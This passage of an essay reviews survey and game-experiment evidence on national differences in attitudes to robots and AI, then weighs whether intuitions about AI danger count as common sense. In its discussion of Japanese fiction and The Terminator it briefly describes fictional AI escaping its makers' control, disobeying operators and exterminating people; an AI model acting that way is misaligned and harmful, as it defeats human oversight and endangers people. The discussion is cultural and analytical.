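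In 2005, Christoph Bartneck and others surveyed Chinese, Dutch and Japanese participants about negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese worried most about the influence of robots on society. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) added Germans, Mexicans and Americans. The Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were concerned about the effect on society and particularly about the emotional side of dealing with robots. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that Japanese people see more robots, in real life and in the media, and so know more about their shortcomings.

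These results contradict the expectation that Japanese people feel warmly toward robots, but they are weak evidence about whole countries. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Bartneck and his co-workers recruited from special-interest groups such as online robot forums. Americans who join a robot forum are probably unusually keen on robots, perhaps more so than Japanese members.

MacDorman and colleagues invited a random sample of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 people at Indiana and 237 at Osaka took part. They asked participants how they felt about robots and gave them an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words with two keys. In one round robots share a key with pleasant words, and in another with unpleasant words. People who are slower when robots share a key with pleasant words are thought to associate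 robots more with unpleasantness. A second version replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. Because 95% of the Osaka group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men at the two universities.

| Measure (men only) | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for robots over people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
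| Warmth towards people (−5 to +5) | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Robots seem safe (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Implicit test, pleasantness (negative favours humans) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit test, weapons (positive links robots with weapons) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Osaka men were about half a point warmer towards robots on an eleven-point scale, but both groups moderately preferred people to robots. On the implicit test, both groups linked pleasant words with humans equally strongly, and both linked weapons with robots, the Americans somewhat more strongly. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that these differences were too small to call Japan a robot-loving society, but acknowledged that professors may not represent their countries.

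Their data also allow a rough test of whether exposure to robots makes people like them more. They counted how often participants had read about robots, watched programmes about them, touched them, attended robot events or built them. The Osaka men had 69% more of these experiences than the Indiana men. But the correlation between experience and a preference for robots was only 0.15 in Japan and 0.13 in the US, so experience accounted for about 2% of the variation in preference in each country. People who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than people who knew them better. MacDorman and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar participants were picturing robots from popular culture. If so, fiction may well make people fonder of robots, apparently in both countries.

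Few researchers have compared attitudes to robots with beliefs about spirits. When MacDorman and colleagues talked to Japanese robotics researchers, many cited Shinto animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but nobody admitted to believing in it. A defender of the religious explanation can answer that religions shape people's habits of thought long after they stop believing. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because people who reject animism would count as evidence for its influence as much as people who believe in it.

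Later comparisons have not settled whether people in Japan are friendlier to robots. In 2020, Lim, Rooksby and Cross reviewed 50 studies of culture and attitudes to robots and suggested that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in countries such as the US, Australia and France, despite seeing more of them. In a 2024 diploma thesis in Vienna, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, Kanya also did not confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country, though she found a cultural difference in how people saw robots in service roles.

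Defenders of this explanation can cite *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022), which studied 669 people in Japan and the Netherlands. The Japanese participants expressed warmer attitudes than the Dutch, but an implicit test showed no difference between them. MacDorman and colleagues had found much the same pattern with the pleasant words. Japanese people may know their country is supposed to love robots and answer accordingly. Or their stated warmth may be sincere, and the implicit test may pick up associations from films and news that they don't endorse. MacDorman and colleagues warn against assuming that an implicit test shows what someone "really believes", so the similar implicit scores don't prove that the stated warmth is insincere.

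### Playing a game against a machine

Researchers can partly avoid these problems by watching what people do when money is at stake. Haring (2015) used an economic game at the University of Tokyo to measure trust in an android, a robot built to look human. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used two games to test whether people treat a machine as fairly as they treat a person.

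In the summer of 2021, the researchers recruited 600 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and compared them with 604 Americans who had played the same games for an earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues. Each participant played once, either with another person or with an AI. The instructions described the AI as being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions much as humans are.

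In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by defecting on a partner who cooperates. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated.

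| Role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test, because this player already knows that the first has cooperated and only has to decide whether to take advantage. Americans were 41 percentage points less likely to be fair to an AI than to a person, while Japanese participants were 10 points less likely. Participants also rated their feelings afterwards from 0 to 6. Americans reported an average guilt of 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese participants reported 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a person.

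These results are the best evidence that people in Japan treat machines differently, and they are stronger than questionnaire answers because being fair to the AI cost people money. When both players had cooperated, Japanese participants reported extreme emotions as readily as Americans did, so a reluctance to use the ends of a scale doesn't seem to explain the difference in reported feelings.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that Japanese people do not exploit machines at all. Each percentage for second players in the Trust game is based on fewer than 100 people, and the odds that a Japanese participant would be fair to an AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a third of the odds for a human partner to somewhat above them. Karpus and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed in Japan. They also could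 not rule out that exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was equally common in both countries. Their data do support a smaller difference between the treatment of machines and people in Japan than in the US, at least in the Trust game.

Karpus and colleagues treat any explanation as speculation for now. They note that Japanese people are more likely than Americans to think robots can feel emotions, which fits the animist account. But they also suggest that Japanese people may worry more about their reputation even when dealing with a machine, or may be more inclined to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's success. More religious participants were not systematically more or less likely to cooperate. That counts a little against the religious explanation, though a question about religiousness may miss people who visit Shinto shrines but don't think of themselves as religious. Karpus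 and colleagues use "culture" to mean only the country where people live, so language, the economy or politics could equally be the cause.

### What the 2026 answers add

Japan's answers to the 2026 Ipsos survey fit the account if one compares them only with American answers. Japanese respondents were about half as likely as Americans to say that AI products and services made them nervous, and more likely to say they were excited. But Ito writes that the Japanese look forward to their robots, which would suggest more excitement than the 47% who reported it, a share far below those in China and India. Low nervousness with middling excitement looks more like calm, or a reluctance to agree with either statement, than affection.

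China poses another problem for this explanation. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China, as Americans might, found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than vehicles with human drivers. The evidence is tentative and covers only traffic. But if it is right, people in China are more willing than people in Japan to take advantage of machines, and they are also far more excited about AI. Sympathy for machines would then have little to do with optimism about AI, and an explanation of how people in Japan treat robots would not explain the gap between China and the US.

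None of these surveys shows that the difference is specific to machines, because Ipsos asked about AI products and the robot researchers asked about robots. Supporting the explanation would take evidence that Japanese and American attitudes differ more about robots than about, say, gene editing or nuclear power. Otherwise, the low nervousness in Japan might reflect a more relaxed attitude to new technology in general. MacDorman and colleagues describe a heroic view of science and technology that developed in modern Japan without opposition from Shinto or Buddhism. If that view explains the survey answers, Astro Boy is one expression of it, and friendly robots did not cause the low nervousness.

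### Who made Japan the robot kingdom

Critics say that the idea of a naturally robot-loving Japan is partly an invention. Selma Sabanovic (2014), who studies how people and robots interact, draws on critical studies of Japanese robotics to argue that robots are presented as native to Japanese culture because of continuing efforts by government and others with an interest in the field. According to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry forecast that the country's robot industry would dominate this century's world market as its car industry had forty years earlier. A 2009 bestseller was titled *Robots Will Rescue Japan!* A government that wants people to buy and accept robots has a reason to describe accepting them as a national tradition.

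Jennifer Robertson, a University of Michigan anthropologist who speaks in the SAPIENS podcast episode *Is Robot Empathy a Trap?* (2018), makes a more political version of the case in her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. She argues that official plans for household robots support a conservative picture of the family, in which machines do the housework and care for the old so that Japan need not admit many foreign workers. MacDorman and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to Japanese robotics, also report that some planners would rather use robots in elder care than bring in large numbers of foreign staff.

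Work and money may explain much of Japan's comfort with factory robots. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the US. MacDorman and colleagues say that Japanese companies retrained the workers whose jobs robots took, whereas American companies more commonly dismissed them. Workers who expect retraining can more easily welcome a robot, even giving it a name and a cap. The loss of their livelihoods also seems enough to explain why the Luddites attacked automated looms, which Ito's professor attributed to a Western discomfort with things that have spirits.

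The number of robots in a country is also poor evidence that its people are fond of them. MacDorman and colleagues quote the researcher Sara Kiesler, who proposes that Japan trained many robotics engineers for its factories and that they then created new markets for their skills. A country could end up with many robots in its factories and exhibition halls this way even if its people had no particular feelings about them.

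Japanese fiction is also darker than this explanation implies. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a comic by Masamune Shirow that Mamoru Oshii filmed in 1995, a program built for government espionage escapes its makers' control, claims to be a living being and demands political asylum. This is close to the loss of control that AI researchers warn about. In *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, which Ito cites as an example of the happy cyborg dreams of his youth, giant machines go berserk and stop obeying their operators, and the teenage pilots suffer terribly. In the 1997 film that concludes the series, nearly all of humanity dissolves into a single being. MacDorman and colleagues note that even the cheerful robot comics show ambivalence about men's desire to dominate the thinking machines they create.

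Defenders of this explanation can answer much of the criticism. The government did not invent Astro Boy, whom Tezuka was drawing decades before the official robot plans, and planners may have chosen robots as a theme because the public already liked them. Japanese audiences were watching mechanical dolls serve tea and shoot arrows some four hundred years ago. European courts admired automata too, including an eighteenth-century Swiss one of a boy writing with a quill, so a liking for such dolls doesn't set Japan apart. But if the state and the robot makers spent decades telling Japanese people that they love robots, many may now sincerely love them. In that case, the critics would have shown only that the cause is recent and political, not ancient and religious.

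Japan's dark robot stories don't refute the account either, since its defenders claim only that friendly robots are more prominent in Japan than in the West. Even *Ghost in the Shell* ends with the escaped program merging with the heroine, which some viewers find hopeful. But nobody in these debates has counted the friendly and unfriendly robots that Japanese and American children encounter, and both sides pick examples that suit them. One could use the critics' method just as easily to argue that Americans love robots, citing R2-D2, Rosie from *The Jetsons* and the gentle robot in *Short Circuit*.

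### Robot companions and machines smarter than people

Even if the defenders are right that Japanese people are fonder of robots, Japanese people may not be less inclined to think AI is dangerous. The studies above used silhouettes of humanoid robots, a robot dog, and an AI partner that chose between two options in a game. The researchers set the AI partner to cooperate as often as people had, so it was no cleverer than the participants. MacDorman and colleagues suspect that their participants had different ideas of a robot. Some may have pictured a factory arm and others a talking humanoid, and hardly any would have pictured a system that outthinks its makers. The studies of AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed do not fill this gap, because they almost never dealt with AI even as capable as people.

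In the games, Japanese participants treated machines better than Americans did but trusted them no more, and possibly less. Before making their own choice in the Trust game, 70% of second players in Japan expected their AI partner to cooperate, compared with 83% in the US. Across both games the figures were 57% and 63%, a difference that may well be due to chance. Intuitions about whether AI is dangerous concern what a powerful agent would do to people, and the Japanese participants showed no special confidence about that.

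The robots in the comics are also a poor guide to superintelligence, because people or human ideals keep most of them in check. A boy detective operates the giant Ironman of the 1956 comic by remote control. The hero of *Gundam* pilots his machine from inside. Astro Boy thinks for himself, but he has human emotions and a wise professor to guide him. A child who loves these stories learns that a strong robot is good when the right person is in charge or when it has a human heart. People who worry about superintelligence would agree, but they worry that nobody knows how to arrange either. The real villain in *The Terminator* is a military computer network that decides to exterminate people, which is much closer to what they fear. Comparing the two traditions therefore partly means comparing helpers with rulers, and a Japanese reader's affection for Astro Boy doesn't show how she would regard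 a Japanese Terminator.

Animism might even strengthen the intuition that AI is dangerous. People who believe a machine has a spirit already accept that it could have purposes of its own, whereas people who see it as a mere tool have little reason to expect it to want anything and may find the idea of it turning on humans absurd. In the *Tsukumogami-ki*, a medieval Japanese tale, people throw out old household tools at the end of the year. The tools come to life, resent how their owners treated them and take revenge by attacking and killing people. They later repent and attain enlightenment as Buddhists.

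## Philosophy, income and trust in government as explanations

Affection for robots could at most explain why people in Japan are hopeful about AI. People in China, Vietnam, Nigeria and Israel are hopeful too, and few people claim that Nigerians or Israelis are especially fond of robots. Pollsters and scholars have proposed other causes that could apply more widely. Each predicts which countries should be hopeful, so surveys can test it.

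| Explanation | Countries that should be most hopeful about AI |
|---|---|
| Ideas about people and nature | Those with Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist traditions, including Taiwan, Japan and South Korea |
| Income and growth | Poorer ones, and those that have grown rich quickly |
| Trust in government | Those where people trust the government to regulate AI |
| Official promotion and news coverage | Those where governments and media present AI as progress |
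| Familiarity | Those where most people use AI |

Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up rich or Confucian, so nearly all the evidence is correlational. Correlations can be strong evidence against an explanation when they don't match its predictions, but they are only weak evidence for it when they do, because countries differ in many ways at once.

### Ideas about people and nature

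According to the philosophical explanation, Western thought places humans above the rest of the world as the only beings with souls or reason, so an intelligent machine looks like a rival. Confucian thinkers place humanity between heaven and earth, as one partner in a larger order. Daoists advise going along with the course of things instead of forcing it, and Buddhists deny that there is a permanent soul, which leaves no fixed self to defend. Someone raised with these ideas might see an intelligent machine as one more participant in a changing world, which need not be a slave or a master.

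The same traditions also support the opposite attitude. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding Daoist text, an old gardener refuses to use a labour-saving device for drawing water because he thinks using machines gives people machine-like hearts. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi urged people to master nature and use it. The texts alone are therefore not enough to predict how their modern readers will feel about AI.

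In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a psychological version of the philosophical explanation. Cultural psychologists distinguish an independent view of the self, in which a person acts on an inert environment, from an interdependent view, in which people and their surroundings influence each other. They trace the interdependent view partly to philosophies that treat people as part of nature. In a pilot study, participants chose their ideal from seven pictures of arrows running between a person and the environment, numbered from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The average choice was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

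In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people each read about an imaginary future AI, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

| Question | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
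|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of a sense of connection with it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy to one with little | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI that deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The Chinese participants still thought control was important, with an average well above the midpoint of 3. The last three rows are more striking, because most of the Chinese participants described an ideal machine as having autonomy and dealing with people on its own terms, which is what worries people with the danger intuition. But they were imagining a home manager or a teaching system, and an ideal AI is presumably one that behaves well. Someone can want an AI like that without wanting to put just any autonomous AI in charge.

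The samples are small and differ in more than culture. About 70% of the Chinese participants were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans, and the Chinese participants were nearly nine years younger on average. The differences in answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI. But these factors and culture together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about control.

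A bigger problem is that Ge and colleagues measured ideas about the environment in the pilot and ideas about AI in the main study, so they couldn't check whether the people who see themselves as part of their surroundings also want connection with AI. They also didn't ask anyone about Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist beliefs. The African Americans wanted connection with AI more than the European Americans did, so people can have this wish without a Chinese philosophical inheritance.

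Stanford HAI reports a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google about using AI for companionship, in which more than 20% of people in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates were "extremely excited" by the idea. Very few people in Japan were, although Buddhism and Confucianism have shaped the country for well over a thousand years.

In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the US about three traffic camera systems. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI spots accidents and offences, and the third also displays offenders' faces and names on roadside screens. Chinese respondents accepted the two AI systems significantly more than Europeans or Americans did. But people in all three regions liked the system with human operators best, which would be surprising if Chinese people felt a special kinship with AI. Authorities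 in China already show jaywalkers' faces on public screens, so the Chinese respondents may also have been judging something more familiar to them.

There is therefore some evidence that philosophy explains what people want AI to be like, but almost no evidence that it explains whether they expect AI to be dangerous, because neither study measured this.

### Fear of AI doctors and judges in twenty countries

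*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, is the broadest test of national differences. They surveyed 500 people in each country, matched to the national population by age and gender. Participants rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist needs each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how much AI "at its full potential" could have each trait. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job, on a scale from 0 to 100.

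Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the US and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. India's high score is consistent with the alarm GlobeScan found among young Indians but conflicts with the low concern Pew found. AI judges were the most or second most feared in every country.

Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job needs. For each person and job, they counted how many of eight traits the person thought AI could supply at the required level. Each extra trait went with about one point less fear, so a person who thought AI had all the traits a good doctor needs would be only about eight points less afraid than one who thought it had none. The pattern did not appear as expected in China, Japan or Turkey. Dong and colleagues do not read much into this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries are likely by chance.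 But these are the three least fearful countries, so the theory does little to explain why fear is so low there.

They also compared fear with national statistics, including GDP per head, the rule of law, religiosity, individualism and an index of how far each country has adopted and invested in AI. None of these correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. This counts against explanations based on income, and also against the philosophical explanation, because individualism is the measure closest to the independent self in the study by Ge and colleagues.

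But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also concerned jobs that people do today, so it can't show what makes some people more afraid of superintelligence.

People were poor judges of how afraid others in their country were of AI. Their guesses were mostly close to their own fear but somewhat higher, and in Nigeria 64% of guesses were above the true average. Offering rewards for accuracy in Britain and South Korea didn't significantly improve the guesses.

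### Income and growth

The worries about jobs and inequality that Pew Research Center recorded in 2026 tended to be greater in richer countries. Income is a plausible explanation, because rich countries have more office workers whose tasks AI can already do, and their citizens have more to lose.

How well income explains the differences depends on the survey question. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI describes, more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Mexico, India, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected the opposite. Japan and South Korea are rich, though. Pew asked about the next 20 years and let people answer that AI would make little difference, and it found that about seven in ten South Koreans expected fewer jobs. If both results are right, South Korea is evidence for the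 income explanation in Pew's survey and against it in the Ipsos survey.

Income explains general attitudes less well. In Gallup's poll, people in rich Singapore and Israel were hopeful, while people in poorer Bangladesh and Egypt were not. South Koreans' views on jobs and inequality fit the income explanation, but their level of general concern does not. Pew found a gap in concern between rich and middle-income countries, but it may mostly reflect people who had never heard of AI.

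Ipsos (2025) found that a country's median age did not explain the pattern. Age was a possible alternative to income as the cause because poorer countries also tend to have younger populations.

Income growth may also matter. People who have watched technology and incomes rise together may expect AI to continue the trend, while those whose wages have stood still may see more to lose. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* offers some support, since the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people think it will benefit the economy. But these two opinions are nearly the same attitude, since someone who likes AI will naturally expect it to help the economy, and the finding doesn't show that past growth caused either one.

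If living through rapid growth made people hopeful about AI, older Singaporeans should be more hopeful than those born into a rich country. Pew found that young Singaporeans were more likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs and increase inequality. But in Canada, France and Sweden, where incomes did not rise comparably between generations, young people were also more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. The difference in Singapore may have more to do with being young and looking for work than with economic growth.

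Income may therefore well explain why Americans worry more than Indonesians or Kenyans about jobs and inequality, but it probably doesn't explain general optimism about AI. There is also little sign that it explains beliefs about extinction, since Italian and Chinese respondents agreed almost equally, on average, that unchecked AI could pose existential threats.

### Trust in government to regulate AI

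People who expect their government to keep AI under control have less reason to fear it. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries in the published results. The average was 54%, and the highest shares were in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). Ipsos suggests that low trust could account for some of Americans' nervousness about AI, and notes that trust is also high in many of the countries where people are most excited about it.

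Answers from four countries show the limits of this. The table sets trust in 2025 beside Ipsos's results for 2026.

| Country | Trust the government to regulate AI responsibly | Excited about AI products | Nervous about AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 65% | 79% | 63% |
| Britain | 39% | 29% | 62% |
| Japan | 32% | 47% | 31% |
| United States | 31% | 33% | 64% |

Japanese people and Americans have similarly low trust in their governments, but Americans are twice as likely to be nervous about AI. Indians are twice as likely as Americans to trust their government and just as likely to be nervous. Trust is more closely linked to excitement about AI than to nervousness, at least in India. But a tendency among Indian respondents to agree with any statement could have raised their figures for trust, excitement and nervousness.

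The American figure also depends on the wording of the question. In a 2025 Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, according to Stanford HAI. The 44% is 13 points higher than the share Ipsos found. Trust also differed by party. IT-Online reports that in Pew's results, 54% of Republicans and their sympathisers trusted the government, compared with 36% of Democrats and theirs.

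Americans may therefore be answering partly about whoever is president, but their concern about AI has not followed the presidency. The share who were mainly concerned jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023 without a change of government, and it was just as high in June 2026 under a president of the other party. Lasting distrust of government can't explain that jump by itself, because it stayed the same, but it could have made Americans quicker to become alarmed when ChatGPT appeared.

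Excitement about AI could also increase trust in government, because people who are excited about AI may see less for a government to get wrong. Alternatively, people who are content with their country may speak favourably about both its government and its technology. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people through a scandal or a change of government and see which opinion changed first.

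China is the most important country missing from Stanford HAI's table of the 2025 results on trust. Even a figure for China would be hard to interpret, because Chinese respondents seem to overstate their trust in the government when pollsters ask directly. Trust in government fits as an explanation for Singapore, where trust and hope are both high, and perhaps for the US, but it remains untested for the gap between China and the US.

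### Official promotion and the news

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Husan Chahal sees similar official enthusiasm elsewhere in Asia. People who mostly hear about AI as a national project may come to like it, or may just learn that they are expected to.

People do not always feel calm about AI where governments and employers promote it. Stanford HAI reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 47 countries, in which more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work. Employees in India, Nigeria, Egypt and China were among the most likely to say that their organisations supported AI. Yet Egyptians were among the least hopeful people in Gallup's poll, and Indians and Saudis were among the most afraid in the study by Dong and colleagues.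 Japanese people were among the least afraid in that study, although Japanese and South Korean employees reported some of the weakest support for learning about AI. The employee survey was online and overrepresented educated city-dwellers in some poorer countries, so its Egyptian respondents may differ from those Gallup interviewed.

News coverage is another explanation. American concern about AI rose suddenly in early 2023, when the letter calling for a pause and Hinton's warnings were in the news, which fits an effect of the media. But the average share of people nervous about AI across the countries Ipsos surveyed also rose, from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Even allowing for changes in the list of countries, concern seems to have risen outside the United States too.

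A direct test of media influence would measure how Chinese and American outlets write about AI, then check whether people who follow the news closely have views closer to those of the outlets they read. The surveys described here do neither, and one scientist's warning in China Daily doesn't show how often the official press prints such warnings.

Comparing Taiwan with mainland China is a rough substitute for the missing evidence. Taiwanese people share a written language and classical traditions with the mainland, but they have a free press and elect their government. If shared traditions made Chinese people calm about AI, Taiwanese people should be calm too. If the cause is particular to the mainland, such as official promotion, Taiwanese answers should look more like American ones. The table divides the gap between the Chinese and American averages at Taiwan's average, using answers on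 a scale from 1 to 7 from the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues.

| Statement | Gap between China and the US | Part between the US and Taiwan | Part between Taiwan and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings benefits (four statements) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Unchecked AI could pose existential threats | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| We risk losing control over our lives | 1.07 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

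Influences that Taiwan shares with the mainland could account for about two-thirds of the gap on benefits, but only a little over a third of the gap on existential threats and about a seventh on losing control. The rest appears only on the mainland, which suggests that lower Chinese worry about danger comes from official promotion, news coverage or self-censorship rather than ancient philosophy.

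Comparing Taiwan with the mainland is a crude test, because they differ in other ways. Taiwan is richer and makes most of the world's advanced chips, which gives its people their own reason to see benefits in AI. The survey was mainly about military AI, and the threat of an attack from the mainland might make Taiwanese people see more danger in AI. Taiwan could therefore share a tradition of calm with the mainland even if the survey answers don't show it.

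### Familiarity, and why countries can differ from their citizens

Within most countries, people who use AI most or have heard most about it tend to be the least worried, but this pattern does not hold between countries. Experience of AI might therefore reassure individuals without explaining national differences. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in both Japan and the US had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Yet in Ipsos's survey, Americans are twice as nervous as the Japanese.

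A country can have calm users and still be more worried than a country with fewer users. Here are two invented countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI | 80% | 30% |
| Worried among users | 60% | 30% |
| Worried among non-users | 70% | 40% |
| Worried in the whole country | 62% | 37% |

In both countries, users are ten points less worried than non-users. But country A, where far more people use AI, is 25 points more worried than country B, because something else makes users and non-users there more worried. The national averages alone could therefore wrongly suggest that AI frightens those who use it. The gap between users and non-users in country B also doesn't show whether worry there would fall as more people took up AI. It would fall if use itself reassures people, but stay the same if calm people are simply the first to try AI.

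A pattern across groups can be the reverse of the pattern across individuals. In the 1930 American census, immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, but states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates, because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was well educated.

Gallup's American results show that familiarity with AI could account for little of the difference between countries. If every American became a daily user and felt as daily users now do, the worried share would fall only from 74% to 68%, which would still be higher than in any other country Gallup has reported. This probably overstates the effect of daily use, since people who already like AI are more likely to use it every day. Occasional users in the US are also more worried than people who have never tried AI, so experience doesn't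 simply reduce fear.

Averages can also make a weak influence on individuals look strong. Dong and colleagues found that the match between AI's traits and a job's requirements explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear among individuals, but 40% of the variation in average fear for each job in each country. Averaging the answers of 500 people largely cancels out individual differences, such as temperament, bad experiences and careless answers. Much of the 40% also came from differences between jobs, since people generally feared AI judges more than AI journalists. Allowing for those differences reduced the figure to 15%.

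Even a complete explanation of why countries differ would explain little about why individuals do. Dong and colleagues built imaginary countries by drawing 500 people at random from the whole survey, and the average fear in those countries varied by the small amount expected from chance. The variance of an average of 500 random answers is about one five-hundredth of the variance of the answers themselves, so one can work back to how widely individuals differed. Their typical distance from the average was roughly 30 points on the 100-point scale, while real countries' averages typically differed from one another by only four to six points. On these figures, a person's country accounts for between about 1% and 4% of the variation in fear, and differences between countries in philosophy, income, trust, promotion and familiarity could together explain no more than that.

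The average American in the study was at least 11 points more afraid than the average Chinese participant. If fear in both countries follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 30 points, a randomly chosen Chinese person would be more afraid than a randomly chosen American roughly four times out of ten.

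## Whether variation defeats the claim to be common sense

Although Chinese and American answers overlap this much, the averages still differ, and someone could argue from the difference that neither intuition about AI is common sense:

1. A proposition may override arguments as common sense only if competent people everywhere accept it once they understand it.
2. Competent people in different countries diverge on the proposition.
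3. So the proposition may not override arguments as common sense.

This argument from variation is valid, and it works for either intuition. It implies that nobody may dismiss a case for the safety of smarter-than-human agents just by calling the danger obvious, or dismiss a case for alarm just by calling it absurd. Either intuition may still be true, and a person who can't use it as a starting point may still be able to argue for it.

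The argument doesn't strictly need differences between countries. Horgan and Yudkowsky are both Americans, and they disagree. The figures from Dong and colleagues imply that nearly all of the variation in fear of AI lies within countries, so if disagreement defeats a claim to be common sense, most of the disagreement that counts against it is between people in the same country. Differences between countries matter because they are harder to explain away. It would be rash to dismiss most of a country as ill-informed or contrary, as a person might dismiss a neighbour.

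### Reid's marks and Moore's certainty

The requirement of universal acceptance resembles a view of Thomas Reid (1710–1796), a Scottish philosopher who relied on common sense in his reply to sceptics. Reid called the judgements of common sense first principles. One of them is that the things we distinctly perceive by our senses really exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* lists the marks by which he recognised them. Denying a first principle is absurd as well as false. People need first principles to survive, and believe them as soon as they understand them. First principles also have "the consent of ages and nations, of the learned and unlearned".

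Reid regarded these marks as typical of first principles but not necessary, so he could accept a first principle that some people reject. Requiring universal acceptance is therefore stricter than his own view. He also thought that consent has authority on first principles because there "every man is a competent judge". Anyone can judge whether there is a table in the room, but few people can judge whether a machine trained on text will acquire goals of its own. On a question like that, Reid gives us no reason to defer to majority opinion or to be troubled when opinion is divided.

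Critics have objected since Reid's lifetime that he merely appealed to the majority. He answered that his first principles are generalisations about how most members of our species form beliefs. His evidence included people's conduct and languages as well as their professed opinions. He pointed out, for instance, that all languages distinguish things from their qualities. He also did not think that everything people find obvious is common sense. *Judgment* (modernised text, 2006), the essay that sets out his first principles, ends with a chapter on prejudices as the cause of error.

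Moore relied on his own certainty that he was looking at a pencil, and a poll showing that a whole country was sceptical would have given him no reason to change his mind. Someone who follows Moore can therefore reject the requirement of universal acceptance and rely on an intuition about AI to the extent that they are certain of it. But disagreement can reduce certainty. If half of Moore's audience had looked at his raised hand and sincerely reported seeing nothing, he would have had a reason to wonder whether his eyes or theirs were at fault.

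The argument from variation affects two uses of intuitions differently. A person deciding what to believe weighs her own certainty, and other people's disagreement is one consideration among many. A person who publicly calls a claim common sense implies that everyone accepts it, so the requirement that everyone accept a common-sense claim is nearly true by definition in public debate. That requirement is too strict as a rule about what individuals may believe.

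The requirement may also be too strict for public debate. Most people today would reject any argument for slavery without waiting to find the flaw in it, yet learned people in many countries, including Aristotle, defended slavery for centuries. A defender of the requirement could reply that those people were not competent judges, because they profited from slavery or never listened to slaves. This is reasonable, but it depends on who counts as competent. People alarmed about AI can claim that the calm ones work for AI companies or live under censorship, and the calm can claim that the alarmed have been misled by films. Unless we can identify competent judges without first looking at their answers, the requirement will exclude only the intuitions we already reject.

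### How far common sense can resist an argument

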